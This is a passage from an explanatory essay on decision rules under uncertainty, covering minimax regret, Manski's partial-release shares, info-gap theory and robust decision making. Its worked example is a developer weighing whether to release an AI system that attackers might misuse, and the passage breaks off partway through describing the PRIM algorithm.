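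Column duplication also has a drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) presents Hurwicz's theorem that a rule can consider only each option's best and worst payoffs if it ranks options independently of the menu, respects domination and symmetry, and ignores the splitting of states. By symmetry, an option worth −40 in one state and +60 in another is as good as an option with those payoffs swapped. Splitting one state then shows that payoffs of −40, −40 and +60 are as good as −40, +60 and +60. Any option worth −40, x and +60, with x in between, is at least as good as the first of these and no better than the second, so x cannot affect its ranking. A release that does harm in one state out of a hundred therefore ranks equal to one that does harm in 99, provided their best and worst payoffs match. People who reason without probabilities may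 accept this, since they have no grounds for saying that 99 states are likelier than one, but most developers would want to distinguish between the two releases.

### Later axioms for regret

Theorists after Milnor mostly asked how much of row adjunction a regret rule can keep. Anderson and Zachary summarise eight axioms from the economist Jörg Stoye that together imply minimax regret. Two of them limit when a new option can change the choice. Under the first, if no option's outcome depends on the state, adding an option cannot change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Under the second, the same holds if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) uses this to detect ambiguity from behaviour. A person whose choice shifts when an option they don't choose is added reveals that they perceive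 ambiguity.

Milnor's proofs assume that the same payoffs are possible in every state. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that without this assumption, the axioms may not single out maximin, which matters for catastrophes. Suppose every option is worth between −3,000 and −2,900 if a rival causes a disaster, and between −40 and +60 otherwise. The symmetry axiom cannot be applied across these two states because they have no payoffs in common. A rule that ignores the disaster and applies maximin to the remaining states then satisfies all the axioms. The same problem arises for minimax regret, which is more surprising because regret never compares payoffs across states directly. Some overlap between the payoff ranges restores both results, given an extra independence axiom. Anyone who cites these axioms for a table with a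 catastrophic state should therefore check that its payoffs overlap with those in the other states.

### An unchosen option that changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that it violates row adjunction. Suppose the developer could instead withhold the system and put the money and staff into a defensive programme that repairs old software in hospitals and utilities. If tools of this kind are harmful, the programme prevents break-ins and is worth +50. If they are beneficial, it wastes scarce engineers and is worth −50.

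| Option | Payoff if beneficial | Payoff if harmful | Regret if beneficial | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +60 | −40 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Defensive programme | −50 | +50 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

Under minimax regret, the developer now withholds. Adding the programme has reversed the choice between releasing and withholding, even though the developer doesn't choose the programme and has learned nothing new about the system. The choice doesn't change under the other three rules. The developer still withholds under maximin, still releases under equal weighting, and still releases under Hurwicz's rule if α is above 0.4.

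Using a range of probabilities does not remove the effect. Suppose p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. When release and withholding are the only options, their largest expected regrets are 32 and 42, so the rule chooses release. When the programme is also available, the figures are 72 for release, 57 for withholding and 77 for the programme, so the rule chooses withholding. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar case in which a player who minimises expected regret is indifferent between three moves but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the third is removed, so no fixed ranking of the moves can describe the player's choices.

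This opens the process to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best in even one scenario, someone can make it win by adding a suitably designed alternative. A supporter of release could respond to the defensive programme by proposing a hurried worldwide launch worth +120 or −200. The largest regrets would then be 90 for release, 120 for withholding, 170 for the programme and 250 for the hurried launch, so the developer would release again. Anderson and Zachary worry about this because the UK's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide each year which network projects to start, and firms that propose projects have an interest in the result.

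Pairwise choices under minimax regret can also form a cycle. Suppose that across three states the first option is worth 30, 20 and 10, the second 10, 30 and 20, and the third 20, 10 and 30. Between two options, minimax regret favours the one with the larger single advantage. So the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each time by an advantage of 20 against one of 10. If a committee used this rule to eliminate options in pairs, the result would depend on the order of the votes.

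Defenders of regret can reply that the menu does change what is at stake. Before the programme existed, a developer that released a harmful system fell short of the best possible outcome by 40. Now it falls short by 90, because it could have been preventing break-ins. Schwarz mentions Amartya Sen's argument that polite people also break row adjunction, as when a guest takes an apple from a full bowl but would leave the last one. The comparison is imperfect, because an extra apple changes whether taking one is polite, while the programme does not change how release affects anybody.

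A more technical reply, which narrows the objection, is that adding an option changes the regrets of the others only if the new option is the sole best in some state. Adding a restricted release worth +10 or −10, for example, leaves the maximum regret at 40 for full release and 60 for withholding. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which people come to prefer a product because a seller has put a plainly inferior version next to it. But the defensive programme is the best option if the system is harmful, so adding it does change the other options' regrets.

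Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median payoff in each state, which is harder to manipulate because one extreme option barely moves a median. This change does not help the developer here. With two options, the median is the average of the two payoffs, and the largest shortfall from it is 20 for release and 30 for withholding. With the programme added, the median is 0 in both states, and the largest shortfalls are 40 for release, 0 for withholding and 50 for the programme. Adding the programme therefore still changes the choice from release to withholding. There is no complete solution either, because Anderson and Zachary prove that any continuous rule based on ordinary regrets that ignores unchosen options amounts to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

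The best defence of menu dependence is Milnor's, that every rule lacks some desirable property. It works less well here because withholding is not the best option at any probability. Release has a positive expected value when p is above 0.4, and the programme has one when p is below 0.5. A coin toss between the two has an expected payoff of +5 in both states, which is better than withholding. A developer who can mix options, for instance by releasing to part of the population, therefore need not accept withholding as the compromise. If mixing is not possible, the developer should at least run the calculation with and without each serious alternative, and explain any reversal to whoever has to approve the decision.

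### Who decides which states to include

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but someone has to decide which states are credible enough to include. If the original table gains a state in which release is worth −70, the largest regret of release rises from 40 to 70. This exceeds the 60 for withholding, so the developer withholds. If the table then gains a state in which release is worth +75, the largest regret of withholding rises to 75, and the developer releases. Fifty more states with values between −70 and +75 would not change the choice.

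Anderson and Zachary show that if a planner can adjust n quantities continuously, and the regrets have a suitably regular shape, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax regret choice, however many the planner considers. A developer setting only a daily query limit for each user could draw up 50 scenarios in a workshop and find that just two of them determined the limit. Anderson and Zachary conclude that in many cases planners replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Maximin has the same weakness.

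Their proposed remedy brings back a limited use of probability. Planners name some core scenarios and attach more extreme versions to each, assuming that an extreme version is no more likely than its core scenario. In the developer's table, let −70 be the extreme version of −40. The expected regret of releasing is now highest when the probability is split evenly between the two, which gives 55. That is below 60, so the developer releases. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) instead weights the probabilities under consideration so that less credible ones count for less. If the −70 state had a weight of 0.5 and the others had full weight, its regret would count as 35.

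Both remedies require judgements that people may be able to make even when they cannot agree on a value of p. Neither settles the case of −3,000. If −3,000 were treated as the extreme version of −40, release would still have an expected regret of 1,520, and the developer would release only if the weight on −3,000 were below 0.02. A regulator and a developer who disagree about whether such a state is credible will get opposite answers from the same rule.

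### Plans made now and choices made later

Minimax regret can also recommend a plan that the planner will not want to follow, and menu dependence is one cause. Suppose the funding for the defensive programme expires at the end of the month. The developer withholds until then. Afterwards, only release and withholding are left, and the developer releases without having learned anything new about the system. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) separates the menu used to calculate regret from the options still open, and gives conditions under which plans stay consistent. If the developer went on comparing release with the lapsed programme, the largest regret from release would stay at 90, and the developer would keep withholding because of an option it no longer had.

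New evidence is another cause. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses a planner who will choose between two treatments after a trial and, before seeing the data, wants the decision rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a coin toss assigns each patient to a treatment, that rule scores each treatment by its number of successes minus half its number of patients, and adopts the one with the higher score. Suppose 550 of 1,000 patients do well on the old treatment and 99 of 100 do well on the new one. The old treatment scores 550 − 500 = 50 and the new one scores 99 − 50 = 49, so the planner must keep the old treatment. Yet the success rates are 55% for the old treatment and 99% for the new one, a gap more than 20 times its standard error.

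The rule goes wrong here because the planner designed it for the states in which regret is hardest to avoid. In those states the treatments' success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points, which is large enough to matter but small enough that a trial can mislead the planner. Once the data have ruled those states out, the planner no longer has reason to guard against them. The example is extreme, because assigning patients by coin toss would almost never put 1,000 on one treatment and 100 on the other. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the probability that the rule rejects a treatment that a standard significance test would accept was too large to ignore, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

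Their other example is closer to a developer's position. An official has two studies of a policy, both from populations that differ from the one the policy is for. The effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the first study's population by up to 2 units, and from the effect in the second's by up to 1. Each estimate has a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study, so if the first finds an effect of 5 and the second finds −0.05, the official must reject the policy. Yet even after subtracting 2 for the difference in populations and 1.96 for sampling error, the first study points to a benefit of at least 1.04. The rule could likewise require a developer to reject a policy that had strong results in one country and flat results in another more similar to the target country.

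The official could make the rule binding, which would prevent the change of mind but guarantee the bad decision. Lim and Park propose planning around the choice the official will actually want to make after seeing the data. At that point, the official keeps only the states that are still plausible, such as those inside a confidence region, and minimises the largest regret over them. Before the data arrive, the official values each plan by averaging these later worst cases, which requires probabilities for what the studies might find but not for the underlying states. The plan no longer has the smallest possible worst-case regret at the outset, but the official will still want to carry it out when the results come in.

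## Releasing to part of the population when the better option is unknown

In most of the cases so far, the developer had to release a policy to everybody or to nobody. But many policies can be released to part of a population, which changes what minimax regret recommends. The economist Charles Manski developed the theory, mainly for medicine and education, where a planner has to choose between a familiar treatment and a new one.

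*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) introduces the idea with an imaginary disease called x-pox. Everybody in a community catches it, and anyone who goes untreated dies. Researchers know that exactly one of two treatments works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for an experiment. A health agency can give everybody the same treatment, which will save either the whole community or nobody, or it can give each treatment to half of the community, which will certainly save half.

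Each person has a 50% chance of surviving whether the agency splits the community between the treatments or tosses a coin to pick one for everybody. Splitting rules out the possibility that everybody dies, but also the possibility that everybody survives, and Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. The case for splitting is stronger if the disease arrives in two waves. Half of the people in the first wave survive, which reveals the treatment that works, and everybody in the second wave can then have it.

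### Deriving the share

Suppose a planner gives option B to a randomly chosen share δ of a large population and option A to everybody else. Suppose also that payoffs are proportional, so that the total is (1 − δ) times what A would yield for everybody plus δ times what B would yield for everybody. Let M(B) be the most by which B could beat A in any credible state, and M(A) the most by which B could fall short of A. The share that minimises the largest regret follows in four steps:

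1. In states where B is better, the regret comes from the people who received A. It is at most M(B) × (1 − δ).
2. In states where A is better, the regret comes from the people who received B. It is at most M(A) × δ.
3. As δ rises from 0 to 1, M(B) × (1 − δ) falls steadily to zero while M(A) × δ rises steadily from zero. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal.
4. Setting them equal gives δ = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]. The largest regret is then M(A) × M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)].

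This share is always between 0 and 1, never at either end, as long as each option is better in some credible state. Manski (2025) explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that treating everybody alike is the best policy in some states and the worst in others. A split is not the best policy in any known state, but it falls short of the best by less than giving everybody the worse option would.

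In the running example, A is withholding and B is full release, so M(B) is 60 and M(A) is 40. The minimax-regret policy releases the system to 60/(40 + 60) = 60% of the population. Its largest possible regret is 24, compared with 40 for full release and 60 for withholding.

The other rules still favour releasing the system to everybody or nobody. When a share δ of the population has it, the payoff is 60δ if the system helps and −40δ if it harms. The worst payoff is −40δ, so nobody gets the system under maximin. The average is 10δ, so everybody gets it under equal weighting. If p is the probability that the system helps, the expected value is (100p − 40)δ, which is also highest at 0% or 100% unless p is exactly 0.4.

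A planner who maximises expected value can still choose to split the population between treatments if they care more about losses than about gains of the same size. In an example from *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005), only one of two treatments for x-pox works, and one has a 70% probability of being effective. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives that treatment to everybody. A planner who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate, which falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, gives it to 70% of people. Individual choice would not produce this split, because everyone would take the treatment more likely to work.

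Giving more weight to losses also changes the minimax-regret share. Suppose society's position is worth 100 if the developer withholds the system, 160 after a beneficial release and 60 after a harmful one. If the developer calculates regret from the logarithms of these values, the share falls from 60% to 48%, because a loss changes the logarithm more than an equal gain does.

Releasing the system to 60% of people and holding a lottery with a 60% chance of full release both have a maximum expected regret of 24. But the lottery results in release to everybody or nobody, so the actual regret may be 40 or 60. Releasing to 60% of people keeps the actual regret at 24 whether the system helps or harms.

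With three or more options, minimax regret does not always require a split. Suppose the developer can build a restricted version worth +36 or −24, which is 60% of the value of full release in each state. Giving this version to everybody has a largest regret of 24, the same as the split, so by this criterion the developer can just as well limit what the system does instead of who has it.

Splitting also weakens the effect of adding an option. When the developer had to choose a single option, adding the defensive programme worth −50 or +50 changed the choice from release to withholding, so the release share fell from 100% to zero. If the developer can scale both release and the programme, adding the programme lowers the release share only from 60% to 55%. The best mixture is then 55% of full release with 45% of the programme, and its largest regret is 49.5.

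### Where the bounds come from

Often the planner knows from experience that the familiar option has value W, but knows only that the new option's value lies between L and U. The formula then becomes δ = (U − W)/(U − L). If withholding is worth 0, the developer's share is (60 − 0)/(60 + 40), or 60% as before.

Bounds can stay wide even with plenty of data. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as samples grow, from identification problems, which would remain with unlimited data. Testing on volunteers creates an identification problem. Suppose volunteers make up 20% of the population, and a huge pilot shows that the average effect among them is +30. If the developer knows only that the average effect on everyone else is between −40 and +60, the average for the whole population lies between 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 40 = −26 and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = +54. The share of the population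 that gets the release rises only from 60% to 54/80, or 67.5%, and recruiting more of the same kind of volunteer would not raise it further. If the developer can tell the two groups apart, it can apply the rule to each separately, releasing to all the volunteers and to 60% of everyone else.

A randomised experiment can also leave wide bounds on a policy's outcome if the policy lets people choose for themselves. In the Perry Preschool Project, 67% of the children in a preschool programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of the control group. Manski shows that if a district offered the programme without requiring it, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%, rather than only between 49% and 67%, unless we make assumptions about who would enrol and how children would respond. Since 67 + 49 = 116, at least 16% of the children must graduate with or without the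 programme. The other 84% might each graduate under only one of the two conditions, in which case the rate would be 100% if their parents all chose correctly and 16% if they all chose wrongly. A trial that assigns people to use an AI system leaves the same uncertainty if the developer then lets everybody decide whether to use it.

Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." He recommends starting with assumptions that almost everybody accepts and adding more doubtful ones in layers. For many drugs, a widely accepted assumption is that a higher dose never makes the treatment less effective or its side effects rarer. Under this assumption, trials that compare only a zero dose with the maximum tolerable dose also give bounds for an untested dose in between.

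The same reasoning could apply to limits on how much each person uses an AI system. Suppose no access is worth 0, full access is worth +10, and an untested version with a daily limit is worth between −10 and +40. Under minimax regret, (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 60% of people would get the limited version and the other 40% would get full access. It is less certain for AI than for most drugs that more use always brings both more benefit and more harm.

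### Changing the share as evidence arrives

Adaptive minimax regret applies the formula again to each new group of people, using the bounds available at the time. Manski illustrates it with a school district considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. The outcome is the number of grades a pupil completes in the next four years. Pupils without the programme complete 2.7 grades on average. The district at first knows only that the average with the programme is between 0 and 4, so it enrols (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5% of pupils.

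A year later, 90% of the enrolled pupils have completed their first grade. The average must be at least 0.9, and because three years remain, it can be at most 3.9. The new share is (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 0.4. Each further year settles one more grade:

| Years since the start | Enrolled pupils who completed that year's grade | Bounds on average grades completed | Share of the new group enrolled |
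|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 70% | 3.1 | 1 |

The share given the new option does not always rise steadily, even if that option is better. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, imagines patients who live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on an old drug and 4.3 on a new one. The planner does not yet know the second figure and gives the new drug to 30% of patients. In the first year, 10% of them die, compared with 20% on the old drug, yet the share then falls to 28%. The deaths lower the upper bound on average years lived with the new drug from 5 to 4.5, which cuts the largest possible gain by a third. The survivors raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.9, which cuts the largest possible loss by only about a quarter. The share then rises to 35%, 50%, 98% and 100%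 in the following years. A developer using this method should therefore not treat every fall in the share as a sign of harm.

In the running example, suppose early evidence shows that release cannot be worth more than +20, while the lower bound stays at −40. The share falls from 60% to 20/60, or one third. If the evidence instead shows that release cannot be worth less than −10, while the upper bound stays at +60, the share rises to 60/70, or about 86%. The largest regret falls to about 13 in the first case and about 9 in the second, because the bounds are closer together.

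The method gives the new treatment to far more people than an ordinary drug trial does. Manski notes that trials for US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval typically give a new drug to two or three thousand people, even if millions have the disease. The FDA then approves the drug for general sale or rejects it. Rejecting a good drug tends to be a permanent mistake, because people stop using it and produce no further evidence. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* proposes that the FDA make the final trials long enough to measure outcomes such as heart attacks instead of cholesterol levels. Meanwhile, the FDA would grant temporary licences that cap sales, and reset the cap as results arrive. A regulator could similarly cap the number of accounts for an AI system.

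Under the adaptive rule, no group has to accept a worse policy so that later groups can learn from it. For the same reason, it may not minimise the largest regret across all groups combined, and when Manski wrote, nobody knew which rule would. The method also assumes that later groups respond like earlier ones, which is reasonable for most diseases but doubtful for an AI system whose attackers adapt to it.

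### Noisy data and rival best shares

The formula assumes that the planner knows the bounds exactly, but in practice estimates also have sampling error. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study a planner who must choose a rule before seeing the data. The rule uses the estimates to set the share of the population that gets the release. In their model, the errors are normally distributed, payoffs are proportional to the share, and even perfect estimates might leave the sign of the effect unknown.

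They prove that the planner can satisfy maximin by ignoring the data and keeping the status quo if two conditions hold. First, the new policy is no better than the status quo in at least one credible state. Second, the status quo's worst payoff over the states where this is true equals its worst payoff over all credible states. The developer's problem meets both conditions, because release is worse in the harmful state and withholding is always worth 0. Chance errors can make a harmful system look good, so any rule that releases after encouraging results would sometimes release in the harmful state, and its average payoff in that state would be below 0. A developer who follows maximin therefore has no reason to run a pilot.

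Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not give a single answer. Suppose a planner has an estimate with standard error σ from one country and has to decide for another, where the effect may differ by up to k. If k is below about 1.25σ, the minimax-regret rule is unique and treats everybody or nobody. Lim and Park's example of an official with two studies falls in this range, since k and σ are both 1 for the study that counts. A deliberate split is unnecessary there, in effect because sampling error already makes the decision partly random.

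If k is above 1.25σ, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and every known one splits the population for some estimates. One rule treats nobody below a lower cutoff and everybody above a higher one, and the treated share rises in a straight line between them. Another follows a smooth curve that approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches them. In a numerical example based on an earlier study, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9. If the estimate is +20, the straight-line rule treats everybody and the smooth rule treats about 92%, so two officials who both follow minimax regret could choose different shares from the same estimate.

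The general theorem also requires that, for every pattern of effects the planner considers credible, the opposite pattern is credible too, as is every average of two credible patterns. The bounds must also be wide relative to sampling error. The theorem does not apply directly to the developer's bounds of −40 and +60 because they are not symmetric around zero. If the planner knows the bounds exactly, Manski's share is the only minimax-regret answer.

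For policymakers who dislike splitting, Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule. It splits the population for a narrower range of estimates than any other minimax-regret rule in a broad class, and only when the estimated bounds include zero. A planner could also square regret before averaging it, which penalises rules that occasionally go badly wrong. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) show in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* that the best rule then always splits. If the trial and target populations are the same and the estimate is one standard error above zero, it releases to about 92% of the population. That share moves towards 50% as the possible difference between the populations grows.

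### The objection from equal treatment

Manski has found that people object to dividing a population between treatments, though nobody minds when an investor divides money between stocks and bonds. If two patients are alike in every way a doctor can observe, it seems unfair to give one of them a worse drug. In the x-pox example, treating everybody alike also makes their outcomes equal, since they all live or all die, whereas splitting the population saves half and lets the other half die.

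Manski replies that a split treats people equally before the random draw, because each has the same chance of receiving the new treatment, but unequally afterwards. He accepts that democracies normally insist on equality afterwards. For example, two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal income tax. But democracies also choose people at random for tax audits, jury service and military drafts. Medical ethics permits randomised trials when nobody knows which treatment is better, which is also when minimax regret recommends a split.

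The comparison with trials is imperfect because most trial participants volunteer, while a planner who divides a whole population does not ask for consent. With an AI system, the lack of consent is less of a problem for users, who can decline access, than for people harmed by others' use of it.

A planner can also account for objections to unequal treatment by subtracting a fixed penalty from the value of any policy that splits the population, as Manski (2023) does in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*. In the running example, the largest regret is 24 plus this penalty for a split and 40 for full release. The developer should therefore split if the penalty is below 16 and otherwise release to everybody. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, limits the claim that the best share is always fractional to cases without large fixed costs or ethical objections to unequal treatment.

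Splitting may also allow a political compromise between a faction that wants full release and one that wants to withhold. If they agree on which states are credible, they can use the formula to calculate what share of the population gets access.

### When harm is not proportional to the share

The derivation assumed that harm is proportional to the share of the population that receives the release. Under that assumption, if full release could do harm of −80, the developer releases to 60/140, or about 43%, of the population, with a largest regret of about 34. But if any release, however small, triggers the full −80, every share above zero has a regret of 80 in the harmful state. Withholding has a largest regret of 60, so a developer using minimax regret withholds entirely.

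If the harm that any release triggers were only −40, the developer would release to everybody, because the largest regret would be 40, below the 60 for withholding. Keeping some people out would forgo benefits without preventing any harm.

This does not contradict Manski's result. The proof in *Fractional Treatment Rules* assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment and that the largest regret changes continuously with the share of people treated. When the first user triggers all of the harm, regret jumps as soon as the share rises above zero.

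Many harms lie between these extremes. The table keeps the benefit at 60 times the share and the harm of full release at about 80, and changes only how the harm grows:

| Harm when a share δ has access | Example | Minimax-regret share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80δ² | Harm arises only when two users' systems interact | 57% | 26 |
| 80δ | Each user adds the same harm | 43% | 34 |
| 30 + 50δ | Any release causes part of the harm | 27% | 44 |
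| 80 × [1 − (1 − δ)¹⁰] | Any one of ten potential attackers can cause all of it | 11% | 54 |
| 80 | Any release causes all of it | 0% | 60 |

A random split gives little protection against rare but powerful misuse, as the case of the ten attackers shows. If the developer releases to a randomly chosen 43% of people, the share given by the proportional formula, the chance that at least one attacker gets access is over 99%. Even at 10%, the chance is 65%. If the developer could identify the attackers, screening users would help much more than reducing their number at random.

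Harm to a system's users is probably close to proportional to the number of people with access. If an AI tutor teaches some pupils badly, giving it to twice as many pupils does roughly twice the harm. Mistakes in medical advice and wasted working time are similar. Harm from fraud may be roughly proportional if each criminal can deceive only a limited number of people, but less so if those with access sell it to others.

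The harm from publishing model weights hardly depends on how many people first receive them, because one person who downloads them can copy them for everybody else. The same may be true of a model that finds security flaws, even with hosted access, since one criminal group can use it to attack hospitals anywhere. If any release would make a rival hurry its own launch, the resulting harm also doesn't depend on the number of users. Many systems could do several kinds of harm at once, so a developer would have to estimate each separately and then add them up.

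The assumption that harm is proportional to access matters most for catastrophes. If the worst case is −3,000 and the assumption holds, a developer following the formula releases the system to about 2% of people. The largest regret is then 58.8, hardly better than the 60 for withholding. Limiting access to 2% of people is also unlikely to reduce a disaster of that size to 2% of its full harm. If even the smallest release could cause a loss of more than 60, minimax regret again leads the developer to withhold.

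Harm that spreads from users to others also makes it harder to learn from a partial release. In Manski's example of climate policy, a government could apply different emissions rules to different firms and households, but it could not confine the consequences to them because "we inhabit one Earth". An AI system that fills public debate with misleading text could cause the same problem. If the harm grew in proportion to the number of users, a partial release would still limit the damage. But a comparison of users with non-users would find no difference, because both would read the same debate. The developer might then wrongly raise the lower bound and expand the release.

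Manski's *Social Planning with Partial Knowledge of Social Interactions* extends the theory to cases where a person's outcome also depends on how others are treated. In these cases, a developer could compare whole regions instead of individuals, much as US states learn from one another's laws. This would work for harms that mostly stay within a region, such as a decline in local schools, but not for hacking, which can affect regions where nobody has the system.

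## Robust decision making: testing policies against many futures

How much access to allow depends on how harm grows with the number of users. A developer may be unsure of that and of many other things, such as how fast organisations install repairs, what attackers can already do, and how rivals will respond. These unknowns interact, so a payoff table would need a column for every combination, too many to fill in by hand. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts use a computer to fill in hundreds or thousands of columns, then look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the method around the turn of the millennium, and planners have used it a great deal for water and climate. "Reasonably well in most of them" can be defined in several ways, and the definition can determine which policy ranks highest.

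### Four meanings of "robust"

Suppose that the value of each option depends only on how many days organisations take to install a repair. Besides releasing in full or withholding, the developer could screen everyone who applies for access, or give the system only to people who maintain software and pay to help their users install the repairs. With invented payoffs, the table might look like this:

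| Option | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +60 | +45 | +25 | −10 | −40 |
| Screened access | +30 | +20 | +15 | +10 | −20 |
| Defenders only | −10 | 0 | +10 | +15 | +20 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some analysts define the most robust option as the one whose worst result is best, as in maximin. Others count the states in which an option's regret is small. A third group counts the states in which the result is good enough, which decision theorists call satisficing.

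The remaining meaning comes from info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. The user supplies a best guess of the state and the lowest acceptable result, r. The robustness of option a is then the largest error h for which u(a, s) ≥ r in every state s within distance h of the best guess. *What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends, as a general standard for rational choice when probabilities are poorly known, deciding what outcome would be good enough and then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

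If a small regret is at most 5, a good enough result is at least +10, and the best guess is 60 days, each measure favours a different option:

| Measure | Full release | Screened access | Defenders only | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | −40 | −20 | −10 | **0** |
| States with small regret | **3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| States with a good enough result | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| Error tolerated around 60 days | Fails at 60 | 0 days | **15 days** | Fails at 60 |

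Screened access ranks above full release under minimax regret because its largest regret is 40, compared with 60 for full release. Full release ranks higher when policies are compared by how many of their regrets are small, because that count doesn't reflect how large the other regrets are.

Analysts have found the same kind of disagreement between robustness measures in real planning problems. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) set out a common framework for calculating these measures and predicting when they will agree, and tested it on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy* applies five measures to policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. Each measure shows a different aspect of robustness, and the study recommends using more than one. It found measures that keep a policy's average separate from its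 spread especially informative. In the developer's table, full release averages +16 with a range of 100 points, and screened access averages +11 with a range of 50. A single score would hide this tradeoff between a higher average and a wider spread.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory examines only futures near the best guess, even though people use it when that guess may be badly wrong. If the best guess is 60 days, the defenders-only option tolerates an error of 15 days. If it is 30 days, that option is not good enough even when the guess is exactly right, while screened access tolerates an error of 30 days. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on a best guess that the developer has little reason to trust.

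Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin. Suppose the developer considers only repair times from 45 to 75 days. The worst results in that range are −40 for full release, −20 for screened access, +10 for defenders only and 0 for withholding, so a developer who follows maximin also picks the defenders-only option.

Ben-Haim replies that the two methods require different information. To use maximin, the developer must first decide how bad things could get. With info-gap theory, the developer states what result is needed and finds how large an error each option could tolerate, without fixing a limit in advance. That is a practical advantage when nobody can name a credible worst case, even if the mathematics is the same. But it does not answer the complaint about the best guess. A tolerance of 15 days is reassuring if estimates of repair times are usually wrong by a week,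 but not if they are usually wrong by two months. The developer has to judge which is true without help from info-gap theory.

### How an RDM study works

In an RDM study, decision makers first work with analysts to set out their goals, the policies available to them, what they do not know, and the model that links these. The analysts then run each policy through many cases, each of which is one state, with a value for every unknown. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails, change it, and run it again.

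*Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a 2000 study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise low-carbon technology. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither, judging them by the present value of world economic output and by mid-century greenhouse gas emissions. The tax rose by a fixed percentage each year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a set market share, or if it failed to reach a smaller share in time.

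Their model simulated producers who choose among high-, medium- and low-emission sources of energy. Producers learn about a new technology by using it or by asking others who have, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it. The researchers took a plausible range for each of the model's 30 uncertain inputs from published work. For example, the input for how strongly energy costs affect economic growth ranged from 0 to 0.1. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the main economic and energy trends from 1950 to 2000. A search algorithm then selected a varied set of 1,611 cases. All of them fit the same history, yet their emissions for the middle of the century differed by up to a factor of ten.

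The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two, so the researchers concentrated on the first two. They identified the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. Four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as producers' caution and slow learning, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did slightly better where the obstacles and the damage were small. Elsewhere, the combined policy had much lower regret.

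Robalino and Lempert then drew a map with the probability of serious obstacles on one axis and the probability of high climate damage on the other, and marked where each policy performed best. The combined policy performed best wherever both probabilities were moderate or high. People who disagree about the probabilities can use such a map to see whether their disagreement affects which policy is best. If their estimates all fall in the same region, they can agree on the policy without settling the probabilities.

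As a last check, the researchers had the computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for cases that would overturn their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on a lucky choice of inputs, but it is not evidence that the model itself is right, because the search tested every case with the model's own equations.

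### Finding where a policy fails

With thousands of results, nobody can see by eye what the failures have in common. Analysts now use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches for a simple description of the cases where a policy fails. A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Suppose that full release fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated cases:

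1. PRIM starts with a box that contains every case, so 20% of the cases in the box are failures.
2. The algorithm tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the cases, from either end of each input's range. Cutting the 50 cases with the fastest repairs might remove one failure and leave 199 in 950, or 20.9%. Cutting the 50 cases with the slowest rivals might remove ten and leave 190 in 950, or 20%.
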